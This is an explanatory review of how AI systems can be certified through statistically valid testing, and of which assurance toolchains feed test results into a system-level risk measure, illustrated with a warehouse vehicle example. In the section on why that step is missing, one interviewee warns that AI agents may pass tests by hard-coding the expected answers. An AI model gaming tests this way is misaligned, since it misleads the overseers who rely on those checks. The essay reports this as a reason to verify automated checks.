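In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) criticised an earlier draft of the EU AI Act for requiring a lot of documentation but no testable level of quality. They want every certification to include a statistical test of the trained model.

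The first is a definition of the application that lets testers draw random samples. No formula can describe every situation a real product will meet, so the definition explains in words how to gather one sample at a time. Informed outsiders should all understand it the same way. For the warehouse, it might cover every obstacle that comes within ten metres of a vehicle, at any company site and at any hour of the year, as recorded by a specified camera.

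The second is a minimum performance requirement derived from a risk analysis. Engineers often treat the probability of a failure as a given and assess the resulting risk. Nessler and his co-authors want them to start from the tolerable risk and make the corresponding failure probability a target for the model.

Finally, testers draw independent random samples from the defined application and calculate how confident they can be that the model meets its target. No information about these samples may reach the developers before training ends, so a fixed public test set cannot be used for certification.

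With a limit of 0.5%, the warehouse detector would pass on its original test set, where its upper bound was 0.39%. But those scenes are not a random sample of what a vehicle encounters if it does 40% of its work at night. For that vehicle the bound is about 1.5%, so the detector would fail. The draft Act required "sufficiently representative" data, and the phrase is still in the final text. Nessler and colleagues call it meaningless for a test set unless the samples were drawn after training, at random, from a well-defined distribution. They also reject the idea that a representative training set guarantees fairness, because training does not give every example equal influence. Only tests of the finished model can show whether it treats groups differently.

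### What random sampling costs and what it can hide

Nessler and colleagues acknowledge that their method often takes a lot of work. A team that retrains every month and has to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence would need about 36,000 new labelled samples a year, even if its models made no errors. Showing a far lower failure rate would take more samples than a team could practically collect. Nessler and colleagues suggest allowing a few controlled updates between full assessments, but they do not say how many or under what conditions.

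An average can also hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose people in wheelchairs make up 0.5% of the obstacles in the warehouse, and the detector misses 20% of them but only 0.1% of all other obstacles. Its overall miss rate is about 0.2%, so it could pass a test with a limit of 0.5%.

The proposal can handle this if the risk analysis identifies the group and gives it its own limit. To show a miss rate below 0.5% for wheelchair users, the team would need 598 scenes with them and no misses. Ordinary random sampling would take about 120,000 scenes to find that many. Sampling the group directly would take far fewer, and Nessler and colleagues allow testers to draw more samples from critical regions if they can justify the calculation mathematically. But the average would still hide a high miss rate for a group that nobody thought of.

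Aviation already limits this kind of averaging. If a failure condition arises only in certain phases of flight or certain operations, the FAA expects it to meet the risk criteria under those conditions, rather than on average over a flight of mean duration. A similar rule for the warehouse would require the detector to meet its limit at night as well as over the whole year.

Testers also learn little about attacks from random samples, since attackers look for unusual inputs on purpose. Nessler and colleagues see the same difficulty with chatbots, because users keep rephrasing a request until they get the answer they want. They think testers could certify a chatbot's responses to typical first prompts, but not everything a determined user might get out of it, which would leave most of a long conversation uncertified.

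The proposal also covers only the learned part of a product. Established procedures would handle the conventional software, and somebody would still have to work out what the detector's miss rate means for the vehicle. Doms works for TÜV AUSTRIA, which sells a certificate based on these ideas, so the company stands to gain if regulators adopt them. This doesn't affect the statistics, but it is a reason to want independent evidence about the costs and benefits, and the paper provides none.

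### Covering conditions instead of counting failures

Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir (2024), in *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems*, approach the Act's requirements differently. They start from the operational design domain, a description of the conditions a system is designed for, such as roads, weather and traffic. They add behaviour competencies, which are what the system must be able to do in those conditions, such as changing lanes.

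The assessment process has six steps. The assessors define the domain and the competencies, plan disturbances and faults to test robustness, and prepare data sets and scenarios. They then run the system and calculate its performance measures. The last step gives a yes-or-no result, depending on whether they can argue that the tests cover enough of the domain, that they know where the system malfunctions, and that the remaining risk is acceptable.

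Stettinger and colleagues also give formulas for the remaining risk. At deployment, one part of this risk is the difference between the conditions the system will meet and those its tests have covered. If the warehouse vehicle will meet 100 combinations of conditions and the tests cover 95, five remain. Those five might make up 1% of the vehicle's work or 30%, and the formula would give the same result. Stettinger and colleagues cite the usual definition of risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but their formula includes neither.

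The second part of the formula divides the conditions the system will encounter by those its competencies can handle. Adding this ratio to the difference mixes two unlike quantities. A system that covers every condition and has every competency it needs would still have a "risk" of 0 + 1 = 1. The formulas are better read as a checklist than as a measurement. Stettinger and colleagues accept that risk varies across the domain, and they leave the thresholds to be agreed later, so their yes-or-no decision has no numerical limit yet.

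Their method does cover things that a random sample from the intended application leaves out. It applies to the whole system, includes deliberate disturbances, and continues after release. If conditions fall outside the certified domain, the vehicle must restrict what it does or stop safely. Nessler and colleagues offer a sounder way to measure failures within a defined application, but mostly leave open what happens outside it. The stop-sign argument by Kläs and colleagues sets a single limit for tested failures and out-of-scope use together, which shows how a team could combine the two approaches.

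## Which toolchains return test results to a system-level measure, and why do so few?

If the warehouse team retrains its detector and the new version misses more obstacles at night, most toolchains report only a lower score for the detector. To return the result to a system-level measure, a toolchain would also have to recalculate how often the vehicle fails to stop, or withdraw the claim that the vehicle is safe enough, without anyone copying numbers by hand.

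No published survey seems to count the toolchains that return test results to a system-level measure. The closest is a review of AI auditing methods in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026), which screened 19,069 records and graded the 13 auditing frameworks it found from 0 to 5 on governance, operations and audit. Level 4 requires explicit thresholds, a continuous supply of machine-readable evidence, and a calculation that combines the evidence into an up-to-date result. No framework reached level 4 on all three. Some had clear audit stages but relied on documents, while others collected evidence continuously but had no thresholds for judging it.

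The review graded published methods, the latest from 2024, so it provides little evidence about software that companies run. The researchers also designed the scale, and the framework they propose, TAIP, reaches level 4 on it. TAIP reduces each piece of evidence to success or failure, then combines these outcomes for a claim, a system or a whole organisation. This discards information needed for a system-level calculation. For example, upper bounds of 0.49% and 0.05% on the detector's miss rate would both count as success against a limit of 0.5%, although the first allows almost ten times as many misses as the second.

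### Pipelines that stop at the component

An ordinary machine-learning pipeline runs each new model on labelled test data, stores the scores and may block a release if a score is too low. Suites for evaluating language models do the same with benchmark questions. Some pipelines handle the statistics carefully. For example, ease.ml/ci calculates how many labels a release test needs. But the scores still describe only the model, so someone has to work out what they mean for the product.

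The tests themselves often have little to do with failure rates. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2024) covers the test code of 11 open-source projects, including software for self-driving cars, speech recognition and recommendations. The study found that developers tested 17 properties, but only 20% to 30% of them frequently, among them correctness, consistency and efficiency. Bias and fairness accounted for 6% in recommendation systems and 3.9% in computer vision. Much of the testing concerned training and the preparation of input data.

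Some of these tests check that a computed number matches an expected one, within a small rounding difference. They can reveal a programming error, but not how often the software will fail in use. The study describes projects as they were a few years ago, and no comparable count for today's language-model software seems to exist.

As early as 2020, *Opening the Software Engineering Toolbox for the Assessment of Trustworthy AI* (Ahuja, Belaid et al.) called for automated tests whose results would feed into a common score or badge, while acknowledging that trustworthiness has no single metric. Many of the tools built since measure individual qualities without combining them.

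*Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (TAID Working Group, 2025), published by the European Defence Agency, lists such tools. Several, such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and CleverHans, attack a model to see how easily it fails. The safeAI-kit from the German company IABG takes annotated images and a trained model, then examines the data, performance, robustness, explainability and uncertainty. The customer receives a report, which a person has to read before the results can affect any claim about the system.

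Ansys, a maker of engineering software, offers a suite that covers more of the chain. Engineers use fault trees and similar analyses to set a safety budget for the system and derive limits on the AI-based component's error rate. They test the component alone, then in a simulation of the whole system. The suite can automate repeated steps, but the agency's document describes no calculation that updates a system-level claim with new test results, and it gives no results from a project.

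A certification scheme built on Jira, a program for tracking tasks, automates the testing but not the final judgement. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues drew on 38 standards, laws and guidance documents to define 139 objectives and 260 ways of meeting them. Jira tracks these, and a separate pipeline built with tools such as MLflow and GitHub Actions monitors the code and data. When either changes, the pipeline trains the model, tests it and stores the results with the model version. They tried the scheme on two image-recognition tasks, classifying skin lesions and detecting vehicles on construction sites. They describe no calculation that combines the test results, and note that many assessment frameworks lack an accepted method for doing so.

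Confiance.ai's welding challenge combines results into a weighted score, but the score describes the inspection component, not the factory's inspection process. The research programs behind HIP-LLM and the cell-based model for classifiers come closer to a reliability measure because they weight failures by use and calculate the uncertainty. They also cover only the language model or classifier, so a team that wants a figure for the product has to add its own model of how the parts work together.

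### Tools that calculate a risk for the system

NASA's AdvoCATE, a program for building safety cases, contains such a model. Denney and Pai added a prototype that imports simulation or sensor data as it arrives. It calculates safety indicators over one or more missions and shows each in green or red beside the barrier or claim it concerns. It also uses new results on a barrier to recalculate the taxiing aircraft's risk of leaving the runway.

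This is the clearest documented case of a test count contributing to a system-level figure, although the figure covers one scenario at a time, such as taxiing at dusk on a wet runway. Denney and Pai have not yet combined the scenarios into an estimate for all the aircraft's operations. When an indicator turns red, people may still have to decide what to change in the aircraft or its safety case. The prototype also needs to be connected to the safety management systems that airlines and airports already use.

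Researchers at Vanderbilt University built their toolchain in stages. According to *Workflow Automation for Cyber Physical System Development Processes* (2020), it covers system modelling, training, verification and assurance, and lets developers automate sequences of these steps. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) adds that parts of a safety case can link to test results. These links help a reviewer find the evidence, but they don't use the results to recalculate a system-level measure.

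*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) estimates a vehicle's risk while it is operating. It starts from a bow-tie diagram, the type that Denney and Pai use to link causes, barriers and consequences, and uses simulated runs to estimate how often each barrier works under different conditions. Emergency braking, for example, becomes less effective in rain and does not work at all if the radar has failed. During a drive, ReSonAte reads the current conditions and multiplies the frequency of each cause by the probabilities that the barriers fail. This takes about 0.3 milliseconds, excluding the time taken by the monitors that supply the data.

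ReSonAte's estimated risk correlated strongly with collisions in 600 simulated runs of a self-driving car. The same simulator supplied the barrier probabilities, so the experiment does not show that the estimates would be accurate on a real road. ReSonAte also assumes that barriers have no common causes of failure, so it can underestimate the risk, as the calculation that assumed independence did for the warehouse vehicle's camera and radar.

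ReSonAte updates its risk estimate automatically when it rains or a radar breaks, but not when a new test result arrives. A follow-up study, *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022), stores the barrier probabilities in lookup tables estimated from calibration data. If a retrained detector misses more obstacles, the risk estimate stays the same until a person or an automated workflow re-estimates the tables.

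### Tools that run the argument again

SRI International's Evidential Tool Bus updates a safety argument rather than a probability. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a car that parks itself. The main claim is that the car will not hit a pedestrian while moving. Engineers write rules stating which subclaims must be true for this claim to hold, and connect each low-level subclaim to a program that produces evidence. The Tool Bus runs these programs and returns either a complete assurance case or the step that failed.

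When something changes, the Tool Bus repeats only the affected steps. If engineers revise the requirements, it first runs the programs that check and formalise them. It then rechecks the car's components only if those programs produce different files. This could save a lot of work in a large assurance case, but engineers still have to write and check the rules by hand.

The published example also shows that an automated argument can accept a testing claim without checking the test results. One program, OpenSBT, searches for scenarios in which the car behaves dangerously. Once OpenSBT has saved its files, the code that connects it to the Tool Bus adds the testing claim to the database without checking how many dangerous scenarios the files contain. The claim therefore shows only that the search ran. Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish whether individual claims are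 valid, and suggest adding confidence scores. A score based on the number of dangerous scenarios would still be a poor estimate of the failure rate, because OpenSBT looks for failures instead of sampling ordinary use.

*ACCESS* (2024) describes a similar approach, tried on an underwater vehicle. When an engineering file changes, the approach traces which parts of the assurance case are affected, and a prototype evaluates the case with operational data. *DesCert* (2022) focuses on collecting evidence. Add-ons to the build software run analysis tools whenever the code changes and store their output in a database for later use in an argument.

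Fraunhofer's pyAC lets data scientists return test results to a system-level measure. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes the tool, which is built on Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine text with runnable code. In the paper's example, a notebook checks for wrongly labelled traffic signs, records the versions of the data and model, and ends with a written conclusion about the assurance claim. Rerunning the notebook can update the numbers, but a person has to decide whether the conclusion still holds.

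| Toolchain | Test data that enter | Calculation | Result | Does a new test result change a system-level claim automatically? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pipeline or evaluation suite | Labelled examples or benchmark questions | Accuracy and other metrics | Component score, sometimes pass or fail | No |
| AdvoCATE | Test counts and data from operation | Updated probabilities in a risk model | Probability of an accident in one scenario | Yes for the risk estimate, in a prototype |
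| Vanderbilt's toolchain with ReSonAte | Simulated runs and live monitor readings | Barrier probabilities, multiplied | Risk under current conditions | Only after re-estimating the barrier probabilities |
| Evidential Tool Bus | Files from testing and verification programs | Logical rules | Complete assurance case or failed step | Yes, if the rules check the result |
| pyAC | Data checks and model tests | Chosen by the data scientist | Versioned evidence and written conclusion | No |
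| Confiance.ai's welding challenge | Tests of six attributes | Weighted average | Component score | No |
| Certification scheme on Jira | Data and model tests after each change | Separate metrics | Evidence for up to 260 ways of meeting objectives | No |
| Ansys suite | Component tests and system simulations | Safety budgets and error limits | Check against requirements | No automatic update described |
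| IABG safeAI-kit | Annotated images and model outputs | Metrics in five areas | Report | No |
| Research programs for reliability models | Test outcomes and shares of use | Weighted failure rate with its uncertainty | Component reliability | No |

The comparison suggests that few publicly documented toolchains return test results to a system-level measure, though companies may have internal tools that do. AdvoCATE and ReSonAte can calculate a system-level risk only because engineers first described how an accident could happen, and the Tool Bus depends on rules that engineers wrote. No program in the table can produce a description of how an accident could happen from test results alone.

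### Why the last step is missing

Nobody has tested the possible explanations against each other. Much of the evidence comes from people who build these tools and from interviews. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields including cars, defence, banking and aviation. They chose the sample for variety, so it cannot be used to estimate how common a problem is.

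One likely reason is that data scientists and safety engineers work separately. Jöckel and colleagues designed pyAC because assurance-case programs, including one from Confiance.ai, mainly serve safety engineers, and few data scientists know them. The TAID Working Group also warns that developers build and test models without the context of the larger system. Neither source measures how often this happens. A shared environment may not be enough either, since Vanderbilt's toolchain could already link test results to a safety case before its researchers built ReSonAte.

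The programs also lack a common way to express claims and evidence. *EMERALD* (2025), a project on certifying cloud services, reports that earlier systems often needed a particular test case for each type of evidence, and that a previous European project had not solved how to harmonise evidence. Formats exist for drawing assurance cases and exchanging safety data, but a program that receives only a document or a pass result cannot recalculate a failure rate. It also needs the number of demands and failures, the test conditions and the oracle.

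Suppliers may not know how customers use the product. A developer of crew-planning software for airlines told Bosch and colleagues that customers own much of the data and the company lacks full access. An engineer who works with underwater vehicles described how one company's sensor, on a second company's vehicle, records a third company's site with no agreement on who owns the data. This is a serious obstacle for anyone selling a general-purpose model, but a weaker excuse for a company that operates its own fleet and can log when its vehicles work.

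Few tools update a system-level measure with data from operation, because that data is unlabelled and judging the outputs takes too much effort. Several interviewees said that the work of checking AI output is growing faster than people's capacity to do it. One warned that agents may pass tests by writing the expected answers into the code, so automatic checks need checking too. But this doesn't explain why tools with thousands of labelled test results don't pass them on. The safeAI-kit, for example, already has the annotations it needs to calculate error rates.

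Frequent releases make the problem worse because evidence about one version may not apply to the next. A software architect for driver-assistance systems told Bosch and colleagues that "right now we don't have the tools or methodologies to have assurance cases", except perhaps for very limited uses. He said assurance methods are two to four steps behind what companies deploy, and he now plans evidence collection over the next four or five releases.

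In another interview, the engineer who works with underwater vehicles said that colleagues had extended a vehicle's autonomy without repeating the test cycle. In a controlled trial, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle, and a safety mechanism shut it down. Frequent releases are a reason to automate testing, and the Tool Bus and the certification pipeline can both repeat work after a change. The supply of fresh, correctly labelled examples is harder to automate.

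Some engineers may also doubt that the resulting number would mean anything. The driver-assistance architect works towards a limit of one failure in 100 million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 82 years with 10,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day. Denney and Pai accept that concerns about using their method for such rare events are legitimate. An interviewee who works in defence said that customers struggle to define an acceptable statistical result, even when they accept that the system cannot always be right. These doubts are reasonable for extreme targets and for scores that mix unrelated qualities. They are much weaker for a claim such as fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 demands, which a team can test directly.

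For systems with modest targets, the best-supported explanation is that standards and laws rarely require the calculation. The certification scheme turns 38 documents into 260 specific ways of meeting objectives, but its developers describe no overall failure probability. If the documents had clearly required one, the scheme would probably include it. AdvoCATE also fits this explanation, since it comes from aviation, where regulators set numerical targets for accidents. However, one example from aviation is not proof, and weak demand would not explain why engineers with extreme targets lack a convincing method.

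### The smallest workable pipeline

For a modest target, a team can avoid modelling how the components combine by testing the complete software. Suppose the warehouse team wants to show that the vehicle's software orders a stop in time on all but 1 in 1,000 approaches to an obstacle. Each demand is one approach, recorded by the camera and the radar. The pipeline plays the recording through the detector, the radar software and the braking code, and counts a failure if the command to brake comes too late. Once the recorded vehicle slows down, a simulator must supply the rest of the approach, so the team must check the simulator against real runs. The team must also test the brakes separately.

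The pipeline has to keep these records:

- the claim, with its limit, its required confidence and the warehouses it covers
- the exact version of the network, code, libraries, settings and simulator
- a list of required recordings, fixed before the tests start, with the conditions of each
- the result for each recording, the version of the oracle, and any manual checks
- a running count of the obstacles that vehicles meet by day and at night.

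The fixed list matters because, without it, a test that never ran can go unnoticed. If the simulator crashes on the 40 hardest recordings, the remaining results may all be passes. Zhang (2026), in *Omission-Safe Conditional Contracts for Evidence-Closed CI Qualification*, studied this problem in systems that test code automatically after each change. A method that inferred the required tests from the surviving records approved 12 of 31 cases that it should have rejected. Zhang's full method, which takes the requirements from the source files, approved none.

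Zhang also collected 240 archived test runs from six open-source projects, including Flask and pytest. By the study's strict criterion, none had enough information to establish exactly which source version had run. These were not AI projects, but the same gap would prevent the warehouse team from connecting a test result to a particular detector. The pipeline also needs a result for every recording, because even a complete record of successful jobs does not prove that every test inside each job ran.

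If all n recordings pass, the pipeline can calculate an upper bound on the failure probability as

$$\text{bound} = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n\,(1-m)} \times \max_i \frac{u_i}{t_i}$$

Here α is the permitted chance of error, and m is the largest share of failures that the oracle might miss. uᵢ is condition i's share of current use, and tᵢ is its share of the tests. The last factor covers the worst case, in which all the failures occur in the condition that the tests under-represent most.

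Suppose the vehicle does between 40% and 60% of its work at night, and the oracle overlooks at most 10% of failures. The team wants to try up to five release candidates on the same recordings with a total error of 5%, so it allows 1% for each. It then needs 6,142 recordings, half by day and half at night, with no failures. At 30 seconds per recording, a person would need about 51 hours to label them.

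The 10% figure also needs evidence. If the team plants 29 known failures that resemble real ones and the oracle detects them all, the team can be 95% confident that the oracle misses fewer than 10% of failures. Allowing for this extra chance of error, the whole claim holds with at least 90% confidence.

During development, the pipeline can run every build on older recordings and show engineers each failure so they can fix the causes. The 6,142 recordings are only for release candidates. The pipeline blocks a release unless every required recording has a result from the exact version under test, none fails, and the bound is no higher than 0.1%. It tells developers only whether the candidate passed, and the team replaces the recordings after the first pass or the fifth attempt. People can still reject a candidate that passes, for example because a separate test shows that it often misses people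 crouching.

A rule that allows no failures will reject some good software. A candidate whose true failure rate is 1 in 14,000 of these approaches has about a one-in-three chance of being rejected. With about 8,850 recordings, the team could allow one failure, and the same candidate would pass nearly nine times in ten.

After release, the pipeline recalculates the bound whenever the pattern of use changes, without needing new labels. If night work rises to 70%, the bound goes up to 0.117% and the pipeline withdraws the claim, even though the software has not changed. The team can then restrict night work or test another 511 night approaches. If the software passes them all, the bound falls back to 0.1%.
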